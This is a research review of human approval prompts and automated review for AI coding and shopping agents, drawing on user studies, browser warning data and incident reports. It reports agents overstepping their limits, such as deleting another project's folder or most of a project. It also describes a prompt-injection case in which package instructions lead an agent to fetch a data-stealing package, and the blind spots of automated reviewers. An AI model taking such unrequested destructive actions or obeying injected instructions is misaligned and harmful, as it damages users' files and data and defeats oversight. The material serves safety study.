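The shell commands that coding agents ask to run can be hard to read, even for a programmer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment with prompts to approve such commands in the company's own coding agent.

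A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an environment created for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they responded to the prompts.

They refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated review, which it calls auto mode, and this blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published counts allow a full comparison:

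| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Human approval would have added little as a second check after the automated review. The right-hand column shows that testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the review missed. Those refusals would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only the doubtful commands might do better, since they would have far fewer prompts to read.

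Testers also did worse as the session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated review's block rate stayed the same. This is the most direct measurement so far of approval fatigue among people using an agent. But Anthropic does not report whether it randomly assigned the number of prompts each tester saw before the planted one. If it didn't, the testers who saw many prompts may have differed in other ways. For example, they may have seen more prompts because they approved quickly and got through more work.

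Fatigue explains only part of the failure. Early in a session, before long repetition could have tired them, testers rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands. Asking less often would have helped them stay at that rate, which is still very low.

In the cost model's example of a $31 payment, a 10-cent prompt was worthwhile only if the user noticed at least 16% of unwanted payments. Anthropic's testers started just above that rate and later fell far below it. Their rates may not apply to shopping, since people can probably judge a price more easily than a shell command. Still, the testers' results show that the inattentive user in the example is realistic.

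### What the tester study leaves open

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was making automated review the default for most Claude Code subscribers, and an agent that stops less often is easier to sell. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic built the reviewer that performed better.

The test environment probably made people less careful, because testers had no personal files or unfinished work on the study's machine and could reasonably assume that any damage was temporary. Knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Refusals are also rare in ordinary work, where Anthropic finds that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, though most of those commands are presumably harmless.

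Anthropic also gives no figure from this experiment for how often the automated review blocked harmless commands, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Yan's results are more informative on this point because they include the required actions that people refused.

Willison (2026), in a blog post that shares the title *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* with Anthropic's own post, accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on. That advice is reasonable if the reviews are rare and deliberate, but the experiment did not test such reviews.

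### Overreach is harder to automate than danger

The two experiments do not show that people are four times better at supervising shopping than coding, because the tasks were too different. Yan's participants read sentences about insurance and messages and saw at most 18 prompts, while Anthropic's testers read commands and some saw more than 50 prompts. Most importantly, buying a $25 lounge pass is overreach only because this user did not request it, whereas a dangerous command is bad no matter who asked for it.

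In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), researchers collected 50 real sessions from six software developers and marked 291 actions that went beyond what the developer had already permitted. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. When the researchers replayed the sessions through Claude Code's automated review, the review stopped only 6 of the 291 actions.

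The 2% is consistent with the 89% because the review looked for actions that are risky in themselves, and deleting a local file usually isn't. The researchers also chose what to count as going too far, using the same definitions as their own rival system, which caught 95.5%. Some of the 291 actions may have been welcome. The test dates from May 2026 or earlier, before the August version, which Anthropic says also checks whether actions fit the user's intentions.

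Yan's reviewing model was given the user's task and identified all seven overreach actions. It also referred three required actions to the user, including the ride to the airport. Seven scripted actions are far too few to establish how reliably the model catches overreach, but the result suggests that a reviewer needs to know what the user asked for as well as what the action does.

### Narrower permissions

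Yan suggests that people might settle more decisions in advance if the rules were narrower, such as one that allows messages to a single person. A small experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* supports this. Sixteen people used two kinds of approval prompt, each for three tasks. The ordinary kind offered "allow", "deny" and "always allow", where "always" covered everything a tool could do. The other let the user limit "always" to a particular scope, such as reading files in one folder.

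People chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions when they could limit its scope and in 13.3% when they could not. The limited permissions let 41.9% of the agent's actions run without another prompt. Any action outside the permitted scope still triggered a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred the design with limits.

Participants could also write their own prohibitions in plain language, such as a ban on sending a tax form to anyone. The software enforced 45 of 48 prohibitions. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos", which is how most people would phrase them.

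The design therefore reduces prompts while still restricting the agent, and it lets people write a rule while looking at a real request, which is easier than imagining a whole category. But the experiment had only 16 participants, who compared the researchers' own system with a plain alternative. Even a well-timed prompt also protects users only if they read it. Before the experiment, only 3 of the 16 said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of them.

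### What the prompt shows

Even a careful reader cannot know to refuse an action if the prompt doesn't show what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The prompt looks fine because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

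The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each. Half of the requests broke a limit that the user had set. Each person saw one of four displays, with 20 people per display:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
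| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoices, the last display showed that the file came from the full records and that approving would send it to the auditor. The user had to decide whether that broke the limit.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising them better may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, people approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the last display than with the log, with a range of plausible values from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. When the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

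The last display gave people better information, but they took twice as long over it as over the short description, and they refused 14% of the harmless requests instead of 8%. At the cost model's rate of a cent per second, the extra 17 seconds cost 17 cents. If 2% of requests are unwanted, the improvement in refusals would justify that time only when an unwanted action would cause a loss of more than about $27. The display therefore suits a payment or a confidential file, but not a grocery item.

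A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) covers three studies of people checking the work of an agent that uses a computer. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and increased their confidence, but it had no meaningful effect on whether their final judgement was right. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, confidence matched accuracy better with the last display than with the others, so the effect probably depends on the design and the task.

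Interrupting people helps a few more of them notice problems with an agent's work. In *Are You Sure?*, a study of 303 people by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), 8.6% noticed a problem when they had only a static notice, 20% when a reminder stayed on screen and 25% when an alert interrupted them.

People can review an agent's work and still miss its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that caused a visible failure, and sometimes had a fault that the available checks did not reveal. People readily found the visible failures. They often missed the hidden faults while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem or misread the evidence when they had it. Users could miss a wrong delivery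 date in a payment prompt in the same way, unless the prompt marks where the order differs from the request.

Supervision can help in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people who used manipulative websites themselves with people who watched an agent use them. In 14 of 16 tasks, the supervisors were less likely to fall for the manipulation. This was largely because they were strict and often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, so some of the protection came from leaving tasks unfinished. Four participants also said they had looked only at the item the agent selected and overlooked manipulative claims about the others.

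### Whether people expect a bad request

People seem to refuse far more bad requests when they know that some are coming. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, players had one minute to approve or deny a coding agent's commands and were told to watch for dangerous ones. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, also from scalex.dev, reports more than 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 plays. Despite the time limit, the average player caught two thirds of the threats.

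| Study | How common bad requests were | Decisions per person | Share people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, four displays | Half of all requests | 12 | 45% to 76% |
| scalex.dev, browser game | Common, and players were looking for them | About 10 per play | About 67% |
| Yan, per-action approval | 7 of 18 | 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic, testers | One per session, without warning | More than 50 for some | 14% |

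The tasks and people differed too much between experiments for the table to prove that how often bad requests appeared is the cause. None of the experiments varied only that frequency, which Hossain and colleagues recommend for future studies. The explanation is still plausible, because someone who has just refused two requests has a reason to read the third, whereas approving 40 harmless ones teaches people that reading is a waste of time.

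According to scalex.dev, two thirds of players approved "npm run analyze", the command they missed most often, even though they were looking for threats. The name sounds harmless, but the command ran a malicious script whose text was on the screen above the prompt. Players also became measurably less careful within the minute, although people playing for a high score under a clock may tire differently from people at work.

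Unwanted actions were much more common in the first three studies in the table than they are with a good agent in ordinary use. The refusal rates in those studies therefore probably overstate how often someone who approves payments or messages every day would refuse an unwanted one. The tester study had a more realistic rate of unwanted actions, but its commands were harder to read than a price or a recipient's name. An experiment with one unwanted purchase among a hundred ordinary ones would be much closer to what users of shopping agents face.

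## Records from agents in use: what users do with repeated prompts

In ordinary use, unlike in experiments that plant bad requests, nearly every approval prompt concerns an action the user wants. The user clicks "allow" and nothing goes wrong. After enough repetitions, reading the prompt seems a waste of effort because it almost never changes the answer, so users start to approve out of habit. This is called approval fatigue, but the term is slightly misleading because well-rested people can do it too. If habit is the main cause, people are likely to pay more attention to prompts that are rare and usually justified.

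### What browser warnings showed

Web browsers had this problem long before AI agents. When a browser detects a possibly dangerous site, it may show a full-page warning that the user can click through. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied more than 25 million of these warnings, using records from Firefox and Chrome users who shared usage data with the browser makers.

| Reason for the warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
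|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two warnings rely on a list of dangerous sites that is almost always right. The third appears when a site's security certificate has a problem. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has set up the certificate badly. So in both browsers, people most often ignored the warning that was most likely to be a false alarm. The warnings also differed in wording and appearance, which may explain part of the gap.

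Chrome's certificate warnings allow a closer comparison because they differed mainly in a short explanation of the error. The most common error, a certificate from an issuer the browser did not trust, accounted for 56% of warnings, and users clicked through 82% of the time. Expired certificates accounted for 18%, and users clicked through 57% of the time. Users also clicked through the most common error faster, with about half the clicks coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

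Akhawe and Felt consider this pattern consistent with fatigue, but it could also arise because the software repeats a question the user has already answered. Someone who had a good reason to trust a site despite its untrusted certificate has no need to think about it again on the next visit. Firefox normally remembered that decision, while Chrome showed the warning every time. Suppose a person turns back from one suspicious site but visits another nine times. The clickthrough rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, though the person made the same decisions in both.

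Making a warning harder to dismiss did not clearly help. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware or fake-site warning and Firefox users only once, but Chrome users got past these warnings more often. Adding a second "are you sure?" to a payment prompt may also do little.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

The largest published records of how people answer an agent's prompts come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of prompts, and in August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Neither post gives the number of users or the period covered, so the increase may not mean people became less careful. Claude Code may have made fewer bad requests by August. The people still answering prompts may also have changed, because automated review had become available.

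An approval rate can't show how attentive users are unless we also know what share of the requests were unwanted. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are unwanted, a user who refuses only those 30 approves 97%. If 100 are unwanted, a user who refuses 14 of them and 16 harmless requests also approves 97%, but lets 86 unwanted actions go ahead. Anthropic's paid testers refused unwanted requests at close to this 14% rate.

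Anthropic accepts that most of the requests are probably safe and routine. Part of its argument that users are inattentive is that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. This does show that users will reject some requests.

The gap is weaker evidence about attention than it seems, because a plan contains many decisions and the user can object to any of them. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each of 16 separate decisions, they would reject 39% of plans without reading any more carefully. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to revise it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the option is labelled "No, keep planning", and the user can then say what to change. Refusing a command halfway through a task is more disruptive.

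Still, the comparison supports asking users to approve plans, where they evidently have feedback to give. It doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous command in a plan.

### How people get rid of prompts

What people do to avoid prompts is better evidence that the prompts are a burden. Anthropic reports three figures for Claude Code:

- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, as of June 2026.
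- 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Many of the rules were far broader than they looked. A user who is tired of approving small Python scripts might allow every command that starts Python. But a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere, so the rule allows almost anything. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules about as broad as that. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. In the first case, nearly half of all users had effectively turned off approval prompts for shell commands, and in the second, about a quarter had. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

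These figures don't measure how many people took a serious risk. The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once, perhaps for a harmless command. Some of the sessions without checks probably ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. Several practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues paid less attention to prompts when they worked in one, which is sensible if the sandbox contains nothing valuable. In their survey, 22% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to answer each time.

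Avoidance also makes the 97% harder to interpret. People who have turned off the checks no longer answer prompts, so they drop out of the figure. "Don't ask again" removes later approvals from the count, as Firefox's memory does. The share of the agent's actions that a person considers must be much smaller than the number of prompts suggests.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who said they often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type.

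People who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not much more careful about its actions. Of this group, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference could be due to chance. However, developers who checked the exact lines the agent had changed were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

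Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers review prompts more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy use could explain the gap, since heavy users may hear about more problems and face more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless, duplicate and suspicious ones. It mainly suggests that warning people about risk is unlikely to make them read prompts.

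### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the safeguards fail. "YOLO mode" is slang for running an agent with approval turned off. The paper draws on 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files or had a flaw that could let this happen. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws.

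They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, used an AI agent to label the full set, and then reviewed its labels. Of the 290 reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that had not been shown to cause harm.

User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run automatically. In 31, the approval prompt did not give enough information for a sensible decision. Some reports involved both problems.

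One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a good reason to allow some deletions, but the protection stayed off after that reason no longer applied.

Even an attentive user could not judge the uninformative prompts from their text alone. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks as routine as the "npm run analyze" command that fooled most players of the browser game, and the user would have to open the script to judge it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32% said they checked the file named in a request and 25% concentrated on the command or title, but neither habit would reveal what such a script does.

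The reports cannot show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than a lost paragraph, and popular tools attract more reports. The 80 cases also do not show how much riskier automatic approval is. That would require knowing how much work agents did with and without it, and whether the user would have refused the harmful action if asked. Someone who read a prompt carefully and still made a mistake might also be too embarrassed to post about it.

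The collection does show that the damage can be serious. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover the files, 40% described some permanent loss, 29% described damage that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% described damage that was easy to fix. In 28 reports, compaction had removed a user's instruction, which supports Summer Yue's explanation for her deleted emails.

Zhong and colleagues propose asking users for approval less often and making mistakes reversible. Their system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes to files until the user has reviewed the combined result. It still asks before the agent reads certain sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. In tests on 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as with its normal safeguards, and users had to step in less.

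### Automated review becomes the default

Companies have responded to approval fatigue by leaving fewer decisions to people. One way is to restrict what the agent can access. Anthropic says running Claude Code in a sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84% in internal use. Another way is to have a model answer the prompts.

In March 2026, Anthropic described how automated review works in Claude Code. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. A second model checks most other actions, such as shell commands, in two stages. The first stage quickly blocks anything doubtful, and the second reasons at more length about the blocked actions and allows those it classifies as safe. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence the decision.

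Anthropic tested this system on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" proposed code changes, the model might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A reviewing model could make the same mistake with Fowler's request to find the cheapest eggs.

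On August 14, 2026, automated review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Anthropic later extended the default to every plan. On October 22, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would start using automated review by default the following week, for individual subscribers and teams. OpenAI had already added a similar option to its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that takes over the user's role when Codex tries to act outside its sandbox.

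People still make some of the decisions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes several cases:

- **A single block.** The agent receives a reason and normally tries another approach. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action for another attempt.
- **Repeated blocks.** After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, automated review pauses and approval prompts return. It resumes once the user approves an action.
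- **The user's own rules.** If the user has set a type of command to "ask", the prompt still appears.
- **No user present.** An unattended run may have nobody to ask. The blocked action does not run, and the agent continues without it.

A user can also type an instruction such as "don't push" (don't upload code), and the reviewing model will then block uploads it would otherwise allow. But compaction can remove the instruction, as Yue believed had happened to hers, so Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

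### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review on real Claude Code sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how much harm it contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting records from a live company database.

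Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. The rate was lower with automated review at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two designs were equally safe. Suppose each design led to 63 seriously harmful sessions. If the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, perhaps because it was more sensitive to blocked actions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind it flagged or how many there were overall.

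Automated review was also optional at the time, so users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest tasks. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, describes turning off automated review when he works on systems that customers rely on, so that he can check each action himself. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because mistakes there have worse consequences.

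Some of the harm in manual sessions may not have been a failure of approval. A user who never asked the agent to delete a database table might still have read the approval prompt and agreed to the deletion. In other sessions, a broad rule the user had set may have allowed the command to run without a prompt.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence that automated review causes less harm. Still, the new design is unlikely to have been much worse for the people who chose it, and the result agrees with the tester experiment, where self-selection was not a problem.

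### Objections to the new default

Willison worries more about prompt injection attacks than about an agent's accidents. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running a test. The download command looks ordinary, but it fetches a second package that steals the user's data. He doubts that any automated reviewer could stop this.

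Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test such attacks. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automated review. This is little evidence of the reviewer's effectiveness, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks without it, with only 0.09% of attempts succeeding on average.

Willison wants more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm. A hidden instruction to send money cannot succeed if the agent has no way to pay. A shopping agent needs to be able to pay, but a spending limit provides some of the same protection.

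Hall reasonably advises people to build up some trust in coding agents before relying on automated review. But a few weeks without trouble are poor evidence about rare failures, as Yue's test inbox showed.

In March, Anthropic said that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and recommended it mainly to people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks. By August, it had made automated review the default for people who had never turned off their prompts, arguing that a typical user doesn't check carefully. It still told users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The two positions are compatible if most people are inattentive, but a careful minority may lose some protection unless they notice the change and switch back.

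### How far this applies to shopping and email

No company appears to have published comparable figures for agents that shop or send email. OpenAI describes the buttons on ChatGPT's approval prompts, including an "Always allow" button for some personal accounts, but does not report how often people press them. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports how often attacks succeeded against the company's browser agent, which now uses the same automated review as Claude Code, but not how often users approved or refused its actions.

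The basic mechanism should carry over, because most purchases and messages an agent proposes will be ones the user asked for, but the number of prompts is likely to be very different. Anthropic says that Claude Code's prompts can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions from a developer each day. Someone who buys groceries once a week and approves only the payment will answer about 50 prompts a year, and so has far less opportunity to form a habit. An email agent that asks before every reply could produce dozens of prompts a day, so the records from programmers are probably a better guide to email than to grocery shopping.

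Programmers may also be more willing than other people to click through. In the browser study, users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 35% of Firefox's fake-site warnings, while Windows users clicked through 9%. But Linux users were more cautious than Windows users about Chrome's malware warnings. The browser records cover the general public, and they show that most people will stop for a rare warning that is nearly always right. A payment prompt differs in that it will usually concern a purchase the user wants.

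The evidence about messages is limited. Vorwerck reports that an engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health uses automated review in every session, but has set it not to approve emails or workplace chat messages. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro uses it for all his own coding, but personally checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so they are probably not typical, but even these enthusiasts did not rely on automated review alone for actions that reach other people.

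Anthropic made a similar exception for deletion in Cowork, its agent for general office work. Even when Cowork is set to approve actions automatically, the user must click "Allow" before it permanently deletes files. Cowork shows few other prompts in this setting, so the deletion request should stand out more than it would among many others.

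## Does asking more often raise trust? Ratings, choices and changes with experience

Asking for approval more often does not reliably make people trust an agent more. In an experiment with 248 people, those who approved every action gave the agent about the same trust ratings as those who approved none. People like an agent to consult them about choices they care about, and they dislike one that sends an email without showing it to them first. But as they gain experience with an agent, many turn the prompts off.

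### What researchers mean by trust

Studies of agents measure trust in three ways, which can give different answers:

- **Stated trust** is what people say in a questionnaire. For example, *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "This AI agent is dependable". It asked separately whether they felt in control of their personal information.
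- **Delegation** is how much people let the agent do by itself, for example by choosing "always allow".
- **Calibrated trust** is trust that matches how reliable the agent is for the task in hand. To measure it, researchers have to know when the agent was right.

A person who distrusts an agent may still let it run unsupervised to meet a deadline, and a person who trusts an agent may still want to approve every payment because it is their money.

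It is reasonable to expect approval prompts to raise trust, because they let the user stop a mistake and because a run of sensible proposals is evidence that the agent is competent. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) cites earlier research in which people became more willing to use an imperfect algorithm once they could change its results.

Prompts could also lower trust. An agent that asks whether it may scroll down a page looks incompetent, and its interruptions are irritating. A prompt can expose a mistake the user would otherwise have missed. In that case, lower trust is a good result because the user has a more accurate view of the agent.

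### Ratings when people are more involved

In a study by He and colleagues, participants worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and setting an alarm. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. The researchers divided participants into four groups, which differed in whether they could edit the plan and whether they supervised the agent through per-action approval. Those who supervised could respond to each proposed action by clicking "Proceed", giving feedback or specifying a different action.

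After the six tasks, participants rated the agent on four aspects of trust. Overall trust averaged 3.5 out of 5. Neither editing the plan nor approving each action significantly changed any of the four ratings. The sample was large enough to detect a moderate effect, but it could have missed a small one.

A person's general tendency to trust such systems correlated much more strongly with their rating (0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match). Part of this correlation may only reflect how people use rating scales, since both scores came from the same questionnaire.

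Being involved also had drawbacks. People who edited plans were less confident in the plans, people who approved actions were less confident in how the agent carried them out, and both kinds of involvement took more mental effort. The lower confidence was reasonable, because the agent ran on GPT-3.5, already an old model when the study appeared, and completed only 54% of the tasks correctly without help.

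Yan likewise found no reliable difference in how much control people felt under the three approval designs described earlier. But ratings rose in a study of Morae, an agent that Peng and colleagues built for blind and low-vision people. Morae pauses when a request leaves several good options, such as three equally cheap drinks in different flavours. Ten people used it for tasks in a shop, a calendar and a document editor, and compared it with OpenAI's Operator and TaxyAI, an open-source agent that made such choices itself.

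| Average per person | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 3.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Confidence in using it independently (out of 7) | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Time | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |

All ten participants preferred Morae and rated it higher for control over their choices, although it took about 50% longer than Operator. They also seem to have tolerated some needless pauses, since in a separate technical test only about 60% of Morae's pauses came where human judges thought one was necessary.

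The agents also differed in ways other than pausing. Morae announced each action aloud and confirmed the result, while Operator showed its work as images from a remote browser, which screen readers could not read. The researchers did not ask participants to rate their trust. Participants said they had to trust Operator more because they could not easily check what it had done, so people may need to trust an agent less when they can easily check its work.

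Morae paused to ask for clarification, and each answer changed what the user got, whereas an approval prompt for a routine step usually changes nothing. This difference may explain why Morae's users welcomed being asked. Most participants in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues similarly preferred checks during a task to a single check at the end. However, one of Morae's users was comfortable with the agent going ahead by itself and suggested letting each person choose how often it pauses.

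### Trust in an agent that sends email

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked people directly whether they wanted to approve an email before an agent sent it, which the surveys described earlier did not do. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five tasks and rate it after each one. One task was to write and send an email to a professor, using a test account.

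The students trusted the agent least with the email, at 3.10 out of 5, and this was also the task where they most wanted it to ask first, at 4.65. They were happy to give it much more freedom to find a file or plan a schedule. They also regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them what it was about to do, even when they rated the result as successful. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret".

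They attribute the drop in trust more to the action being visible to other people and impossible to undo than to how much was at stake. A task with higher stakes, checking which version of an assignment to submit, did not produce the same drop, but in that task the agent only checked the files and did not submit anything. The email was the only task in which the agent contacted another person, so the study cannot separate the effect of irreversibility from that of visibility to others.

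The study also had no comparison group in which the agent asked before sending, so it is good evidence that sending an email without approval damages trust, but weaker evidence that asking first would prevent the damage.

### Whether people trust the agent when they should

He and colleagues also measured calibrated trust by asking people whether they trusted each plan and each result to be correct. An answer counted as calibrated if the person trusted a good plan or result, or distrusted a flawed one.

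| User's role | Calibrated answers about plans | Calibrated answers about results | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 66% | 54% |
| Approves each action | 50% | 65% | 53% |
| Edits the plan | 50% | 64% | 47% |
| Both | 50% | 65% | 56% |

The figures for results exclude tasks where the user's edits had made the plan worse. None of the differences in average calibration scores was significant.

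Half the agent's original plans were good and half were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would score about 50% on calibration. People came close to trusting every plan. Depending on the task and group, 75% to 97% of answers were calibrated for the three good plans, compared with 3% to 27% for the three flawed ones. At least 90% of people in every group trusted the flawed plan for booking a television repair.

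The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so knowing that a task was risky was not enough to make people suspicious. He et al. think the plans were convincing because they were neatly organised and covered most of what the user asked for.

User involvement did help with some errors. In a trip-planning task, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. It got the right result at most 6% of the time when it acted alone, compared with 22% to 23% when people approved each action, so most people who approved each action still ended up with the wrong result.

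Editing also made all three good plans worse on average, including the one for setting an alarm. Asking users to improve a plan that is already right gives them a chance to break it, which a choice between "allow" and "deny" does not.

A convincing account of an agent's work can mislead people, as a convincing plan can. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants judged whether an agent had answered a question correctly. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The gap is a rough estimate, because the tasks differed between displays and only 12 people took part. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

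In the final study, 12 new participants tested the new display mentioned earlier, a more polished version of this list linked to the full record of the agent's work. Each judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary record, and half the answers were wrong. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the ordinary record. The published figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each, so the new display did not help them catch more wrong answers. The small gain came from people rejecting fewer right answers.

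Their confidence changed more than their accuracy:

| Average confidence (out of 7) | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| When accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| When accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the ordinary record, people were less confident when they were accepting a mistake. This doubt is useful because it can prompt someone to check again before paying, but it disappeared with the new display. The samples are small, but a designer who measured only confidence would have judged the new display a success.

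The new display did save people about 40 seconds when they caught an error, which could matter a lot to someone who checks an agent's work daily. It marked each requirement as met, not met or unknown, based on the agent's own account. If that account was wrong, the user saw a green tick beside the mistake. The researchers suspect these ticks contributed to the false confidence. A payment prompt that reads "matches your request" could have the same effect unless something other than the agent checks the match.

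### What people let an agent do

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied delegation more directly in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, which is separate from the survey of developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues. Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 US adults to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant might share with a tool, people could choose to share it always, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it.

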